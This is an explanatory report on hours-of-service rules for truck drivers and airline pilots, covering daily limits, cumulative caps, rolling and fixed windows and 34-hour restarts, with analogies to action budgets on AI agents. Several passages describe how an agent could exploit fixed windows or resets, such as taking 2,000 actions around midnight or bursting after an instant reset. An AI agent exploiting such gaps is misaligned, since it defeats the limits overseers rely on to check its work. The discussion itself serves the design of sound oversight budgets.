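# Hours-of-service limits, rest resets and electronic logging, and what they imply for budgets on AI agents

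## Why working hours are limited, and the basic rules for drivers and pilots

Hours-of-service rules are legal limits on how long truck drivers, bus drivers and airline pilots may work before they must rest. In the United States, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) writes the rules for trucks and buses, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes those for pilots. Both agencies limit work in a single day and in total over longer periods. Most truck drivers must also log their hours, which they did on paper for decades and since 2017 have mostly done through an electronic device connected to the engine. These long-standing safety rules are a precedent for deciding how much an AI system that works on its own for hours or days may do before a person has to check it.

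### Why regulators count hours

Working hours are limited because fatigue is dangerous. A tired driver reacts late and is slow to assess a situation, and in an 80,000-pound truck at highway speed a short delay can kill. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2011), a major revision of the truck rules, reviewed the research and concluded that crash risk generally rises with hours worked, both over a day and over a week. An earlier proposal, FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers; Driver Rest and Sleep for Safe Operations* (2000), drew on records of fatal truck crashes. In about a fifth of the crashes whose records listed fatigue as a factor, the driver had been at the wheel for 13 hours or more, when the legal limit was 10. Those figures came largely from telephone interviews with truck owners, a quarter of whom refused to answer the question about hours, so the data probably miss some long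 shifts. Time of day also matters, and the relative risk of a fatigue crash peaked between 4 and 6 a.m.

In a 1999 letter that FMCSA reproduced, Jim Hall, then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (the federal accident investigator), wrote that no chemical test for fatigue compares with those for alcohol and drugs. Investigators infer fatigue from witness statements, the hour of the accident and the person's recent work and sleep. If inspectors could test drivers for fatigue directly, much of the counting of hours would be unnecessary.

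Estimates of how many accidents involve fatigue therefore depend on the method. When US Coast Guard researchers scored ship accidents on reported symptoms and on hours worked and slept in the previous day, the share of serious vessel accidents that they classed as fatigue-related rose from 1.2 to 16 percent. For trucks, FMCSA guessed in 2000 that fatigue played a primary or secondary part in 15 percent of fatal crashes, though the records cited it directly in only 4.5 percent. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's trade body, replied that the share in official statistics was 5 percent at most. In its final rule, FMCSA (2003) estimated that tired truck drivers caused between 196 and 585 deaths a year. The trucking companies that fought the proposal still disputed little of the underlying science of fatigue.

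Truck drivers, like most other people, cannot assess their own fatigue accurately and often do not notice that their performance has slipped, FMCSA found in 2011. Hours serve as a proxy for fatigue, which nobody can measure directly, because anyone with a clock and an honest record can count them. The agency acknowledged that a rule cannot ensure that drivers are rested, only that they have enough time off to rest. The National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulations* (2016) gives the limits two purposes, to restrict time on task and to leave room for sleep.

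None of this yields a particular number. The regulators who wrote the first federal rules in the 1930s admitted that they had no statistics showing how long a driver can safely work. They reasoned instead that someone who works 16 hours in 24 cannot also eat, dress, travel home and sleep for eight. Seventy years later the evidence was better, but it still could not separate the crash risk of any two adjacent hours of driving. FMCSA began its 2011 revision preferring a 10-hour driving limit but kept the limit at 11. A 10-hour limit might have saved more lives, but it would have cost more, and in most of the agency's calculations the 11-hour limit had the higher net benefit. A federal appeals court had already struck down the 11-hour limit in 2007, partly because, as FMCSA (2019) recounts, the agency had not explained how it plotted crash risk against hours of driving. FMCSA reinstated the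 limit within months. The evidence supports a limit of about this length, but choosing 11 hours over 10 is a judgement about costs.

### A truck driver's day

US law counts duty time and driving time separately. Duty time runs from the moment a driver starts work, or has to be ready to work, until the employer releases him or her from all responsibility for it. According to the legal text reprinted in J. J. Keller's *§395.2 Definitions* (2025), this includes waiting for dispatch, inspecting and repairing the truck, loading and unloading, giving a urine sample for a drug test, and any paid work for somebody else, even outside trucking. Driving time is the part of duty time spent at the controls of a commercial vehicle in operation. Under FMCSA guidance, a driver who operates other equipment while steering must record that time as driving, but one who cannot do both at once may record the equipment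 work as duty time without driving.

FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* describes the daily limits for drivers who carry goods. When a driver comes on duty after 10 consecutive hours off, a window of 14 consecutive hours begins. Within that window, the driver may drive for at most 11 hours, and must stop driving for at least 30 minutes after a total of 8 hours of driving without such a break. A separate cap limits duty time over 7 or 8 days, and 34 hours off can restart the 7- or 8-day count.

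Suppose a driver comes on duty at 6:00 after a full night off.

| Time | Activity | Duty time so far (hours) | Driving time so far (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00–6:30 | Inspects the truck | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6:30–11:30 | Drives | 5.5 | 5 |
| 11:30–13:30 | Waits at a warehouse and unloads | 7.5 | 5 |
| 13:30–19:30 | Drives | 13.5 | 11 |

At 19:30 the driver has used up the 11 hours and must stop driving, half an hour before the window closes at 20:00. The warehouse stop counted as the break, because any 30 consecutive minutes without driving qualify, even if the driver is working. Had the warehouse held the truck for four hours instead of two, the window would have closed after only 9.5 hours of driving, and the driver would have lost the other hour and a half. An ordinary nap would not have prevented this, since time off duty in the middle of a shift does not extend the window. Drivers with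 a sleeper berth, however, may split the 10 hours of rest into two periods, one of at least 7 hours in the berth and the other of at least 2 hours, and neither then counts against the 14. After 20:00 the driver may not drive but may go on unloading or doing paperwork. In 2011 FMCSA dropped a proposal to end the working day when the window closes, because it could not adequately analyse the costs or the benefits.

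Bus drivers may drive for 10 hours after 8 hours off, and may not drive after 15 hours on duty, but time off duty during the shift does not count toward the 15. The 14-hour window for truckers counts all the time that has passed since the shift began, including breaks. Truckers have long resented the difference. In 2018 the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, petitioned for the right to stop the 14-hour clock once a shift for up to three hours. FMCSA proposed a similar pause in 2019, but left it out of the final rule, *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020).

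The agency is considering the idea again. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) describes two trials that it is preparing for 2027. One would let drivers pause the window, and the other would test different ways of splitting rest in the sleeper berth. Garner-Bunch's *Rethinking the clock* (2026) reports that in October FMCSA published its plans for collecting data from participating drivers. According to NewsRadio WFLA's *Trump Administration Eases Truckers' Driving Hours Amid Fuel Crisis* (2026), the government also relaxed the ordinary limits in mid-September, extending hours to 16 a day for drivers in good standing under a 90-day waiver that it justified by high fuel costs.

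### A pilot's day

The rules for pilots centre on the flight duty period. Under the FAA's *§ 117.3 Definitions* (2014), this runs from when a pilot has to report for duty with the intention of flying until the aircraft is parked after the last flight, with no plan for the same crew to move it again. Duty also includes any other task the airline requires, such as training, office work and travel as a passenger to or from an assignment. The online guide *Concept Model* gives the standard definition of flight time, which runs from when the aircraft first moves under its own power for a flight until it comes to rest after landing.

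If a pilot reports at 7:00, flies three legs, parks at 17:30 and then rides home in a passenger seat until 19:30, the flight duty period is 10.5 hours and the duty time is 12.5 hours. If the passenger ride had come between two of the legs, it would have counted toward the flight duty period.

*Table B to Part 117* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, limits this period to between 9 and 14 hours for a crew without relief pilots, depending on when the period starts and how many flights it includes. A pilot with three flights who starts at 7:00 may be on flight duty for 13 hours, so the day above is lawful. The same schedule with a 4:30 start would break the rule, because the maximum is then 10 hours. The table thus accounts for the body clock, unlike the 11- and 14-hour limits for truckers.

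FMCSA defended the difference in 2011 by arguing that pilots cross time zones quickly, often have long stretches off after several hard days, and need intense concentration mainly at take-off and landing, whereas truckers share the road all day with motorists who have no special training. The FAA also prohibits a pilot who reports being too tired to fly safely from accepting an assignment, and the airline from giving it, however few hours the pilot has worked. This rule relies on pilots to judge their own fatigue, and the research on truck drivers found such self-assessment unreliable, so the rule can supplement the table but hardly replace it.

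### Who must comply, and who checks

The truck and bus rules apply to commercial vehicles in interstate commerce. In 2000, FMCSA described these as vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, those that carry more than a set number of passengers, and those with placarded hazardous cargo. Transport within a single state falls under that state's own rules, which often follow the federal ones. Under the text in FindLaw's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles*, no carrier may permit or require a driver to exceed the limits, and no driver may exceed them, however many carriers he or she works for. Changing employers therefore does not restart the count.

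The many exceptions show how much lobbying and local circumstances have shaped the rules. eCFR's *§ 395.1 Scope of rules in this part* runs from paragraph (b) to paragraph (x). Drivers who meet snow, fog or unusual traffic that they could not have foreseen get two extra hours. Farm haulage within 150 air miles is exempt during planting and harvest. In Alaska, truck drivers may drive for 15 hours. Drivers carrying bees may skip the 30-minute break while the bees are aboard. Short-haul drivers who return to base within 14 hours need not keep the standard log, but their employers must still record when they start and finish.

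States do most of the enforcement, having agreed to adopt the federal rules as state law in return for certain federal grants. State inspectors compare drivers' logs with supporting documents. FMCSA also uses the logs when it investigates carriers, and courts accept them as evidence of violations.

### From the first federal rules to 2020

Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), then the federal regulator of trucking, power over drivers' hours in the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. The main steps since then are these:

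- 1937: the ICC limits drivers to 15 hours on duty in 24, of which at most 12 may be work.
- 1938: it replaces the 12-hour work limit with 10 hours of driving in 24, and cuts daily rest from 9 hours to 8.
- 1962: it drops the 24-hour reference but keeps the 10 hours of driving and the 8 hours of rest.
- 2003: FMCSA raises rest to 10 hours and driving to 11, creates the 14-hour window and introduces the 34-hour restart.
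- 2011: it adds the 30-minute break and tightens the restart, a change that Congress later suspended.
- 2020: it ties the break to 8 hours of driving instead of 8 hours since the last break, and loosens the sleeper-berth and short-haul rules.

In 1962 the ICC removed the 24-hour reference from the 10-hour driving limit, which allowed drivers to spend more than 10 hours at the wheel in a day. FMCSA gives the example of a driver who starts just after midnight on Monday, drives until 10:00, rests for 8 hours and drives again from 18:00 to midnight. That driver spends 16 hours at the wheel in one calendar day, with each stint inside the 10-hour limit. The ICC never clearly explained why it made the change, and the rule stood for four decades.

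### AI agents and action budgets

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions in software, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages, often for hours or days. An action budget caps how much an agent may do before it must stop or someone checks it, and the cap can count actions, time, money or estimated risk. Limits on people's working hours are relevant to such budgets because they deal with problems that accumulate. According to Transport Topics' *Controversy Nothing New to Hours Changes*, the first federal regulators set a daily limit to prevent too much fatigue in one day and a weekly limit to prevent fatigue from building up over several. Checking an agent's actions one at a time can miss accumulated risk, just as a daily limit alone can miss accumulated fatigue. Suppose a reviewer blocks any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of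 causing harm, and each of an agent's actions carries exactly that chance, independent of the rest. The reviewer would allow every action, but the chance of at least one harm in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*, which is about 1 percent after 100 actions, just under 10 percent after 1,000 and 63 percent after 10,000. The hazard, meaning the chance that the next action causes harm, stays constant in this example, and the total risk rises only because the agent keeps acting. For a truck driver, the hazard itself also rises during the shift, which is why the law requires rest as well as limiting hours.

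## Cumulative caps and the windows they are counted over

A cumulative cap limits a driver's or pilot's total hours over a window of several days or longer. It restricts how many long days they may work in a row, which daily limits do not. To write a cap, a regulator has to choose which hours to count, how many to allow, and how long the window is, and each choice affects who has to stop.

A truck driver who spends five hours loading and five hours driving on each of six days accumulates 60 hours of duty time but only 30 of driving time. One US cap bars driving after 60 duty hours in seven days, so this driver has to stop driving. The European Union's weekly cap is 56 hours of driving time, so under that cap alone the driver could drive for another 26 hours.

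Caps also differ in what happens at the limit. US truck drivers who reach the cap, like those who reach the end of the 14-hour window, may not drive but may do other work, and those hours still count toward the total. For pilots, the cap applies in advance, so an airline may not schedule a flight, and a pilot may not accept it, if the planned hours would take the total over the cap.

### The caps in force

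The truck rule, as reprinted by FindLaw, bars driving after 60 hours on duty in any 7 consecutive days, or after 70 hours in any 8 if the carrier runs trucks every day of the week. A carrier that runs daily may put some or all of its drivers on the 60-hour cap instead, according to FMCSA's archived *Guidance for § 395.3*. Bus drivers have the same two caps under eCFR's *Maximum driving time for passenger-carrying vehicles*.

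eCFR's *Cumulative limitations* lists four caps that apply together to pilots at US passenger airlines. They date from FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012). Airline pilots in Europe have six caps, listed in CAA's *ORO.FTL.210 Flight times and duty periods*, the version of the EU text that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority still applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) sets two caps for truck drivers, and a 2020 revision changed neither number.

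| Who | What counts | Cap (hours) | Window | Weekly average at the cap (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US truck drivers | Duty time | 60 | 7 days, rolling | 60 |
| US truck drivers, daily carriers | Duty time | 70 | 8 days, rolling | 61.3 |
| US airline pilots | Flight duty period | 60 | 168 hours, rolling | 60 |
| US airline pilots | Flight duty period | 190 | 672 hours, rolling | 47.5 |
| US airline pilots | Flight time | 100 | 672 hours, rolling | 25 |
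| US airline pilots | Flight time | 1,000 | 365 days, rolling | 19.2 |
| European airline pilots | Duty time | 60 | 7 days, rolling | 60 |
| European airline pilots | Duty time | 110 | 14 days, rolling | 55 |
| European airline pilots | Duty time | 190 | 28 days, rolling | 47.5 |
| European airline pilots | Flight time | 100 | 28 days, rolling | 25 |
| European airline pilots | Flight time | 900 | Calendar year, fixed | 17.3 |
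| European airline pilots | Flight time | 1,000 | 12 calendar months, rolling | 19.2 |
| EU truck drivers | Driving time | 56 | Monday to Sunday, fixed | 56 |
| EU truck drivers | Driving time | 90 | Any two consecutive calendar weeks | 45 |

The US and European pilot rules both set caps of 60 and 190 hours, but the European caps are stricter because they count all duty, while the US caps count only flight duty periods. If the pilot in the earlier example, who rode home as a passenger after the last flight, worked five such days in a week, the total would be 52.5 hours under the US rules and 62.5 under the European rules, so the schedule would break only the European 60-hour cap.

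A regulator can therefore loosen a cap without changing its hour limit. Under eCFR's *Scope of rules in this part*, specially trained drivers of trucks built to service oil wells do not count waiting time at a well site as duty time. They can spend far more than 60 hours a week at work, in the ordinary sense, and still be allowed to drive.

The European pilot caps cover scheduled and charter flights. Air taxis, air ambulances and single-pilot flights still follow older EU rules and national law. On 8 September 2026, the European Commission sent the Parliament and Council a draft, reproduced in Europalov's *Felles regler for sivil luftfart* (2026), that would give these flights their own updated rules.

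### A rolling count over nine days

A rolling window always ends at the present moment, so old hours drop out as new ones are added. FMCSA's *Interstate Truck Driver's Guide to Hours of Service* (2022) illustrates the 70-hour cap with one driver's hours over ten days. The table below uses those hours, starting from the first Monday, and changes only the last day, which is a day off in the guide. The driver starts with no hours counted toward the cap.

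| Day | Hours that drop out overnight | Count at start of day | Left before driving must stop | Duty time worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | 0 | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| 2, Tuesday | 0 | 10 | 60 | 8.5 |
| 3, Wednesday | 0 | 18.5 | 51.5 | 12.5 |
| 4, Thursday | 0 | 31 | 39 | 9 |
| 5, Friday | 0 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 6, Saturday | 0 | 50 | 20 | 12 |
| 7, Sunday | 0 | 62 | 8 | 5 |
| 8, Monday | 0 | 67 | 3 | 6 |
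| 9, Tuesday | 10 | 63 | 7 | 7 |

On the second Monday the driver has three hours left but works six, bringing the count to 73. This is lawful as long as the last three hours involve no driving. At midnight the 10 hours from the first Monday drop out and the count falls to 63. The driver now has seven hours available instead of ten, because Monday's three extra hours come out of Tuesday's allowance. If the driver uses all seven, 8.5 hours are available on Wednesday, the same number he or she worked on the first Tuesday. Anyone who works up to a rolling cap gets back each morning only the hours worked eight days before, so a light day in one week forces a light day in the next. Under the restart rule for trucks, a long enough rest can clear the whole count.

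The oldest day's hours all drop out of the count at once. In one case in FMCSA's *Hours of Service Examples* (2022), a driver reaches 70 hours at 13:00 on a Monday and drives for one more hour from 15:00. That hour is a violation, even though ten old hours will drop out at midnight.

The truck window moves in steps because carriers add up whole days, each starting at an hour the carrier chooses. An "eight-day" window therefore covers barely more than seven days just after a new day starts, and the full eight by the end of that day. The FAA avoided this for its shorter pilot windows by defining them in consecutive hours, 168 for one week and 672 for four.

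### What a fixed window lets through

The EU counts truck driving hours by calendar week, from 00:00 on Monday to 24:00 on Sunday, and the weekly count then resets to zero. This is easy to track because a driver needs only one running total, whereas a rolling count requires the hours for every day in the window.

If a cap of *B* hours is counted over fixed, back-to-back windows, someone can work 2*B* hours in a stretch no longer than one window without exceeding the cap in either window. They do this by working all *B* hours at the end of one window and the next *B* at the start of the following one. The total cannot exceed 2*B*, because a stretch of that length touches at most two windows.

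For an EU truck driver, 2*B* would be 112 hours of driving in seven days. Daily limits rule that out, since they allow 9 hours of driving a day, or 10 on two days of each calendar week. The British government's guide *EU and AETR rules on drivers' hours* shows that six days at those limits (four of 9 hours and two of 10) add up to 56 hours. A driver can still exceed 56 hours in six days that span two calendar weeks, by driving 9 hours on Thursday and Friday and 10 on each of the next four days. Saturday and Sunday use up one week's long days, and Monday and Tuesday use up the next week's. The total is 58 hours, with neither calendar week over 56. An AI agent needs no sleep, so nothing comparable would limit it. With a budget of 1,000 actions per calendar day, it could take 2,000 in the minutes around midnight.

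Over longer periods, the fortnightly cap is the tighter limit. The weekly cap alone would let a driver drive 56 hours every week, or 112 in two. The fortnightly cap allows at most 90 in any two consecutive weeks, so a driver who uses the full 56 in one week can drive no more than 34 in the week before or the week after. Daily limits aside, it also reduces the maximum for any seven days that straddle a Sunday night from 112 hours to 90.

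The fortnight is counted in calendar weeks, so a driver can exceed 90 hours in a fourteen-day period that starts midweek. The fourteen days from a Thursday to a Wednesday, for example, touch three calendar weeks. A driver could drive 38 hours from Thursday to Sunday, 34 in the next full week, and 29 from Monday to Wednesday. The total would be 101 hours, with no two calendar weeks exceeding 90.

European pilots had a larger gap of this kind around New Year. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) announced in *EASA welcomes new flight time limitations rules* (International Airport Review, 2013) that new rules would limit flight time in 12 consecutive months to 1,000 hours instead of 1,300. A pilot who flies 100 hours every 28 days reaches the old figure in 364 days. A cap of 900 hours per calendar year does not prevent this, because a pilot can fly 650 hours in the second half of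 one year and 650 in the first half of the next. The current rules have both annual caps. The calendar-year cap keeps the long-run average down, and the rolling cap limits how much flying a pilot can bunch around 31 December.

Longer windows also need longer records. The preamble to the European Union truck regulation states that the two-week cap is unenforceable unless roadside checks cover the whole two weeks, and sets the goal of letting inspectors verify the day of the check and the previous 28 days. In the United States, drivers who log on paper keep a copy of each day's page for eight days, which matches the longest truck window there.

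### Why pilots have several windows

Pilots have to satisfy all their caps at once, and the short and long windows serve different purposes. If the annual cap of 1,000 flight hours were the only cumulative one, a US pilot on the daytime maximum, which ALPA, the Air Line Pilots Association, gives as 9 hours of flight time, could fly every day for 111 days and then not fly again until the following year. The cap of 100 flight hours in 672 hours (28 days) prevents such a burst, but on its own it would allow 1,300 flight hours a year.

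If the short cap allows *b* hours per window and the long cap allows *B* hours over *k* such windows, the long cap adds a restriction only when *B* is less than *kb*. For US pilots' flight duty periods, four weeks at the weekly cap of 60 hours would come to 240, which is more than the four-week cap of 190. A pilot who has worked three weeks at 60 hours has only 10 hours left for the fourth.

In addition to its weekly and four-weekly caps, Europe limits pilots to 110 duty hours in 14 days, which spreads their work more evenly. A pilot who works 60 hours one week may work only 50 the next. Over four weeks, a pilot working up to the limits might do 60, 50, 60 and 20 hours, whereas the US caps would allow 60, 60, 60 and 10. EASA proposed the 14-day cap, along with the rolling annual one, to protect against cumulative fatigue. The European rule also requires airlines to spread the 190 hours as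 evenly as practicable over the 28 days, which is harder to check than a numerical cap.

US truck drivers have no cap counted over more than eight days. A driver who works up to the 70-hour cap all year is on duty for about 3,190 hours, even without taking any rest that resets the count. The EU's fortnightly cap allows about 2,340 hours of driving a year. European truck drivers also have limits on total working time. In Britain, according to the government's *Annex 2 working time rules*, these are 60 hours in any single week and an average of 48 over a reference period of 17 or 26 weeks. Because of the average, a driver who works a 60-hour week has to make up for it with shorter ones within a few months.

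### Counting across employers

Hours rules cap each person's total work, rather than the work done in one job or vehicle, because fatigue carries over from one employer to the next. The truck caps apply "regardless of the number of motor carriers using the driver's services", and duty time includes paid work outside trucking, so hours at a second job also count. FMCSA uses the example of a part-time job at a restaurant. A driver on the 60-hour cap who waits tables for 10 hours a week has 50 hours left for trucking.

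A US driver may follow Canada's looser limits while in Canada, but the hours worked there count toward the US cap on return. FMCSA's archived *Guidance for § 395.3* warns that such a driver may have to stop driving for a time after re-entering the country. The EU similarly includes driving outside its territory in the daily and weekly totals. If a driver has one employer that uses the 60-hour cap and another that uses the 70-hour cap, the full-time employer, not the driver, decides which applies.

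The pilot clause is narrower. It covers "all flying by flightcrew members on behalf of any certificate holder", meaning any company that the FAA has certified to operate flights, and flying for programmes that manage jointly owned aircraft. Flying for a second airline therefore counts in full, but an evening job in a restaurant does not count, even though a pilot would lose as much sleep to it as a truck driver would. The EU truck caps fall in between. A driver must record work in another job and may not treat it as rest, but that work does not count towards the 56-hour or 90-hour driving cap.

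All of this depends on each employer knowing about the others. EU law requires drivers who work for several companies to inform each of them. A US driver starting in interstate commerce must have a log or a signed statement of the hours worked over the previous seven days. Under FMCSA guidance, a carrier is liable for violations it had, or should have had, the means to detect, so it cannot protect itself by not asking. Still, much of the information comes from the driver, who may have reason to leave hours out. The same difficulty arises when several AI agents share one account, or when one agent works through several accounts.

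### Equal hours by day and by night

Two truck drivers each work six ten-hour shifts in a week, one from 7:00 to 17:00 and the other from 21:00 to 7:00. Both have 14 hours off between shifts, and both reach 60 duty hours, when the 60-hour cap requires them to stop driving. But the night driver works from 2:00 to 6:00 on every shift, a total of 24 hours a week, and the day driver never works those hours. US pilot rules, as ALPA sets them out, define almost exactly these hours as the "window of circadian low", when people are sleepiest. The risk of a fatigue crash also peaks within these hours, according to the figures FMCSA used in 2000. The night driver also has to sleep by day, which sleep research treats as a handicap in itself. A 60-hour cap for both is therefore either too loose for the night driver or too strict for the day driver.

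A weighted count could separate them. If each hour between 2:00 and 6:00 counted as an hour and a half, the night shift would add 12 hours to the count instead of 10, and the driver would reach 60 after five nights. None of the caps in the table above works this way. Logs already show when a driver worked, so the weighted total would be easy to calculate, but a regulator would have to justify the weight, and FMCSA already had trouble justifying a limit of 11 hours of driving instead of 10.

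Regulators have instead adjusted the daily limits for night work, as the FAA did in its table of flight duty periods. The FAA also limits US pilots who report between 20:00 and 5:00 to 8 hours of flight time, compared with 9 for those who report during the day. Europe's 2013 rules cut the longest night duty from 11 hours 45 minutes to 11 hours. EASA's *CS FTL.1.205 Flight duty period (FDP)* limits crews on consecutive night duties to four flights per duty, and requires airlines to rank types of night duty by how likely crews are to be badly fatigued when they begin their descent. British truck drivers who work at night may work no more than 10 hours in 24.

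A completed night duty, though, adds as many hours to the cumulative count as a day duty of the same length. European regulators knew this was a weak point, and EASA's draft of the pilot rules provided for a later review of how disruptive schedules affect the cumulative limits. The count doesn't reflect individual differences either. The FAA regulated factors that cause fatigue "in most individuals", so a pilot who sleeps badly has the same 60-hour limit as one who sleeps well. EASA's *Fatigue Risk Management* calls hour limits a baseline and tells airlines to also monitor operations and collect fatigue reports from crews.

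## Restart rules: when a long rest sets the count back to zero

US truck drivers can reset their rolling count of hours to zero by taking 34 consecutive hours off, instead of waiting for old hours to drop out day by day. This restart lets them work far more hours over a month than the 70-hour cap suggests, which made it one of the most disputed parts of the truck rules.

### A restart is not a required rest

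Under the regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, any period of seven or eight days "may end with the beginning of" at least 34 consecutive hours off duty. Hours worked before the rest therefore do not count in the next period. A driver who reaches 70 duty hours at 20:00 on Friday and stays off duty until 6:00 on Sunday has all 70 available again.

Restarts are optional. A driver who works 8.75 hours every day totals exactly 70 hours in any eight-day period and may drive every day of the year. Restarts also don't have to be planned. In 2003, FMCSA gave the example of an on-call driver who works two 14-hour shifts and then has no work the next day. Once the driver has been idle for 34 hours, a new period begins.

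US airline pilots must take a long rest in addition to staying within their caps on hours. Under the rules that ALPA reprints, a pilot must have had 30 consecutive hours free from all duty within the 168 hours before any flight duty period or period on call, and the airline must set this rest in advance. A pilot who has not had it may not fly, however few hours they have accumulated. Taking the rest does not reduce those hours, and eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* sets out the four pilot caps with no clause that resets any of them.

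Suppose a truck driver on the 60-hour cap and a pilot both work from 7:00 to 19:00, Monday to Friday. The truck driver completes 34 hours off at 5:00 on Sunday and can then start a new 60-hour count. The pilot has met the weekly rest requirement by 1:00 on Sunday, but all 60 hours still fall within the past 168, so the cap keeps the pilot off flight duty until 7:00 on Monday, when the oldest hours begin to drop out.

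The FAA's legal letters also treat the rest and the caps separately. FAA (2013) concerns a pilot assigned ten consecutive days of duty while the airline was switching to the current rules. The agency had already decided that the caps did not apply to flying under the old rules, but it held that the rest requirement did, so the assignment was illegal. FAA (2015) explains that the airline must check for the 30 hours of rest at the start of each flight duty period.

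A pilot's daily limit depends on the hour duty starts, which an airline may read in local time or in the pilot's home time. According to FAA (2014), the choice holds for a whole series of duty periods. After 30 hours of rest, a new series begins and the airline may choose again, but the hours already flown still count. The FAA did not regard 30 hours of rest a week as a full remedy for fatigue, and it also limits pilots to three consecutive nights of flight duty, or five if they get a two-hour rest each night.

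### From 61 hours a week to 82

Without restarts, a driver limited to 70 hours in eight days can average at most 61.25 hours a week (70 ÷ 8 × 7). FMCSA calculated in 2011 that restarts raise this maximum to 81.7 hours. A driver who alternates 14 hours on duty with 10 hours off reaches 70 hours after five shifts, which take 110 hours including the four rests between them (5 × 14 + 4 × 10). Another 34 hours off brings the total to 144 hours, or six days, so the driver can work 70 hours every six days. A single week can include 84 hours of work, with shifts from Monday to Friday and another on Sunday.

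Let *B* be the cap, *T* the least time in which a person can use it up, and *R* the rest that resets the count. Someone who uses up the cap in time *T*, rests for *R* and repeats works *B*/(*T* + *R*) of all hours. For the truck driver that fraction is 70/(110 + 34), and multiplying it by 168 gives the hours worked per week. The table keeps the 14-hour shifts and changes only the length of the restart.

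| Rest that clears the count (hours) | Full cycle (hours) | Weekly average (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, the ordinary daily rest | 120 | 98 |
| 24 | 134 | 87.8 |
| 34, the current rule | 144 | 81.7 |
| 48 | 158 | 74.4 |
| 58 | 168 | 70 |
| 82 | 192 | 61.25 |

With a 10-hour restart, the cumulative cap would have no effect, because the daily pattern of 14 hours on and 10 off already limits drivers to 98 hours in seven days. A driver on these shifts would gain nothing from an 82-hour restart compared with the plain rolling cap. Drivers who haul only oilfield equipment may already restart after 24 hours off, according to eCFR. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which represents roadside inspectors, suggested a 48-hour restart in the 2011 rulemaking.

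A driver can sometimes average more hours a week by restarting before the count reaches the cap, *B*. One who does nothing but drive, in 11-hour shifts, can fit six shifts and a restart into 150 hours, which averages 73.9 driving hours a week. Using the last four hours of the cap would require another 10-hour rest first, which would lower the average to 71.7.

As *R* shrinks to zero, the average approaches *B*/*T*, the pace at which the person would have worked without a cap. If *T* also shrinks to zero, the average grows without limit, however small *B* is. The truck cap still limits hours after a restart only because daily rest keeps *T* at 110 hours or more and the restart takes a day and a half.

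Limiting how often people may reset restores a cap on how much they can use in any window. If the rules allow one instant reset in any window, a person can use at most *B* before the reset and *B* after it, so no window contains more than 2*B*. Someone who works in bursts can reach 2*B* repeatedly by using *B*, resetting, using *B* again and then waiting one full window for the second *B* to drop out of the count. A truck driver cannot do this because 70 hours of duty takes most of five days, but an AI agent that uses up its budget in minutes could.

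In 2011 FMCSA limited truck drivers to one restart every 168 hours, counted from the start of one restart to the start of the next. A driver on the 144-hour cycle therefore had to wait another 24 hours before beginning a new restart. None of the 70 hours dropped out of the eight-day window during that wait, because the window is longer than 168 hours, so the average fell to 70 hours a week. One week could still contain 81 hours if the driver worked less the following week.

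### Why the agency chose 34 hours

FMCSA's predecessor proposed a 24-hour restart in 1992 but withdrew it for lack of safety data. In 2000, FMCSA instead proposed requiring every driver to take a weekly "weekend" that included two periods from midnight to 6 a.m. Trucking companies objected to this more than to anything else in the proposal. They argued that it would push night-time trucks onto crowded daytime roads, and that most drivers slept properly every night and had no large sleep debt.

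The American Trucking Associations (ATA) proposed the 34-hour restart instead. This is one 10-hour daily rest plus one full day, so a driver who stops at 20:00 can start again at 6:00, the same start time as before. ATA argued that this gave drivers time for two sleeps of seven or eight hours and avoided switching them between day and night work. It also cited research suggesting that people with a large sleep debt may need two nights to recover.

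Others in the industry wanted fewer restrictions. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) thought the daily limits were enough and opposed any limit on cumulative hours. Landstar, a large carrier, opposed the compulsory weekend, arguing that no amount of sleep can make up for sleep already lost and that a tired driver needs much less than a 32- to 56-hour break. This argument also weakens the case for a restart, because if a long rest cannot make up for lost sleep, there is little reason for it to reset the count of the hours that caused the loss. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, drew the opposite conclusion from the research and asked for at least 56 hours off, including three nights.

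In 2003, FMCSA replaced a proposed compulsory weekend with the 34-hour restart, which lets drivers work more. The agency acknowledged this in the same document, calling restarts "exceptions to the general rule" whose only purpose is to allow more productive time. It still judged that the whole package, with longer daily rest and a fixed 14-hour window, would save lives.

### Three court rulings and two new conditions

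The consumer group Public Citizen and its allies sued. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the whole 2003 rule because FMCSA had not considered the rule's effect on drivers' health, which the law requires it to do. Congress kept the rule in force while the agency wrote a replacement. The new rule, issued in August 2005, also included the restart.

The court's 2007 ruling against the 11-hour driving limit also struck down the restart. FMCSA had not let the public comment on its crash-risk model or explained how it accounted for the cumulative fatigue that longer weeks might cause. The court did not find that 34 hours was too short. FMCSA restored both provisions through an interim rule that December and made the rule final in November 2008. Safety groups and the Teamsters union sued again, and in a 2009 settlement the agency agreed to reconsider the rule.

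The revision that followed kept the 34-hour restart, but from 1 July 2013 drivers could use only one restart per 168 hours, and each restart had to include two periods from 1 to 5 a.m. FMCSA's *Questions and Answers Hours-of-Service (HOS) for Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers* (2012) explains that a driver who works close to 14 hours a day, week after week, builds up a sleep debt that two nights reduce but do not eliminate.

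The two-night condition did not lengthen the rest a daytime driver needed, since the 34 hours from 19:00 on Friday to 5:00 on Sunday already include both required nights. Regular night drivers needed much more time off. In FMCSA's example, a driver who works from 23:00 to 10:00 six days a week would need 61 hours off to get both nights and return at the usual time.

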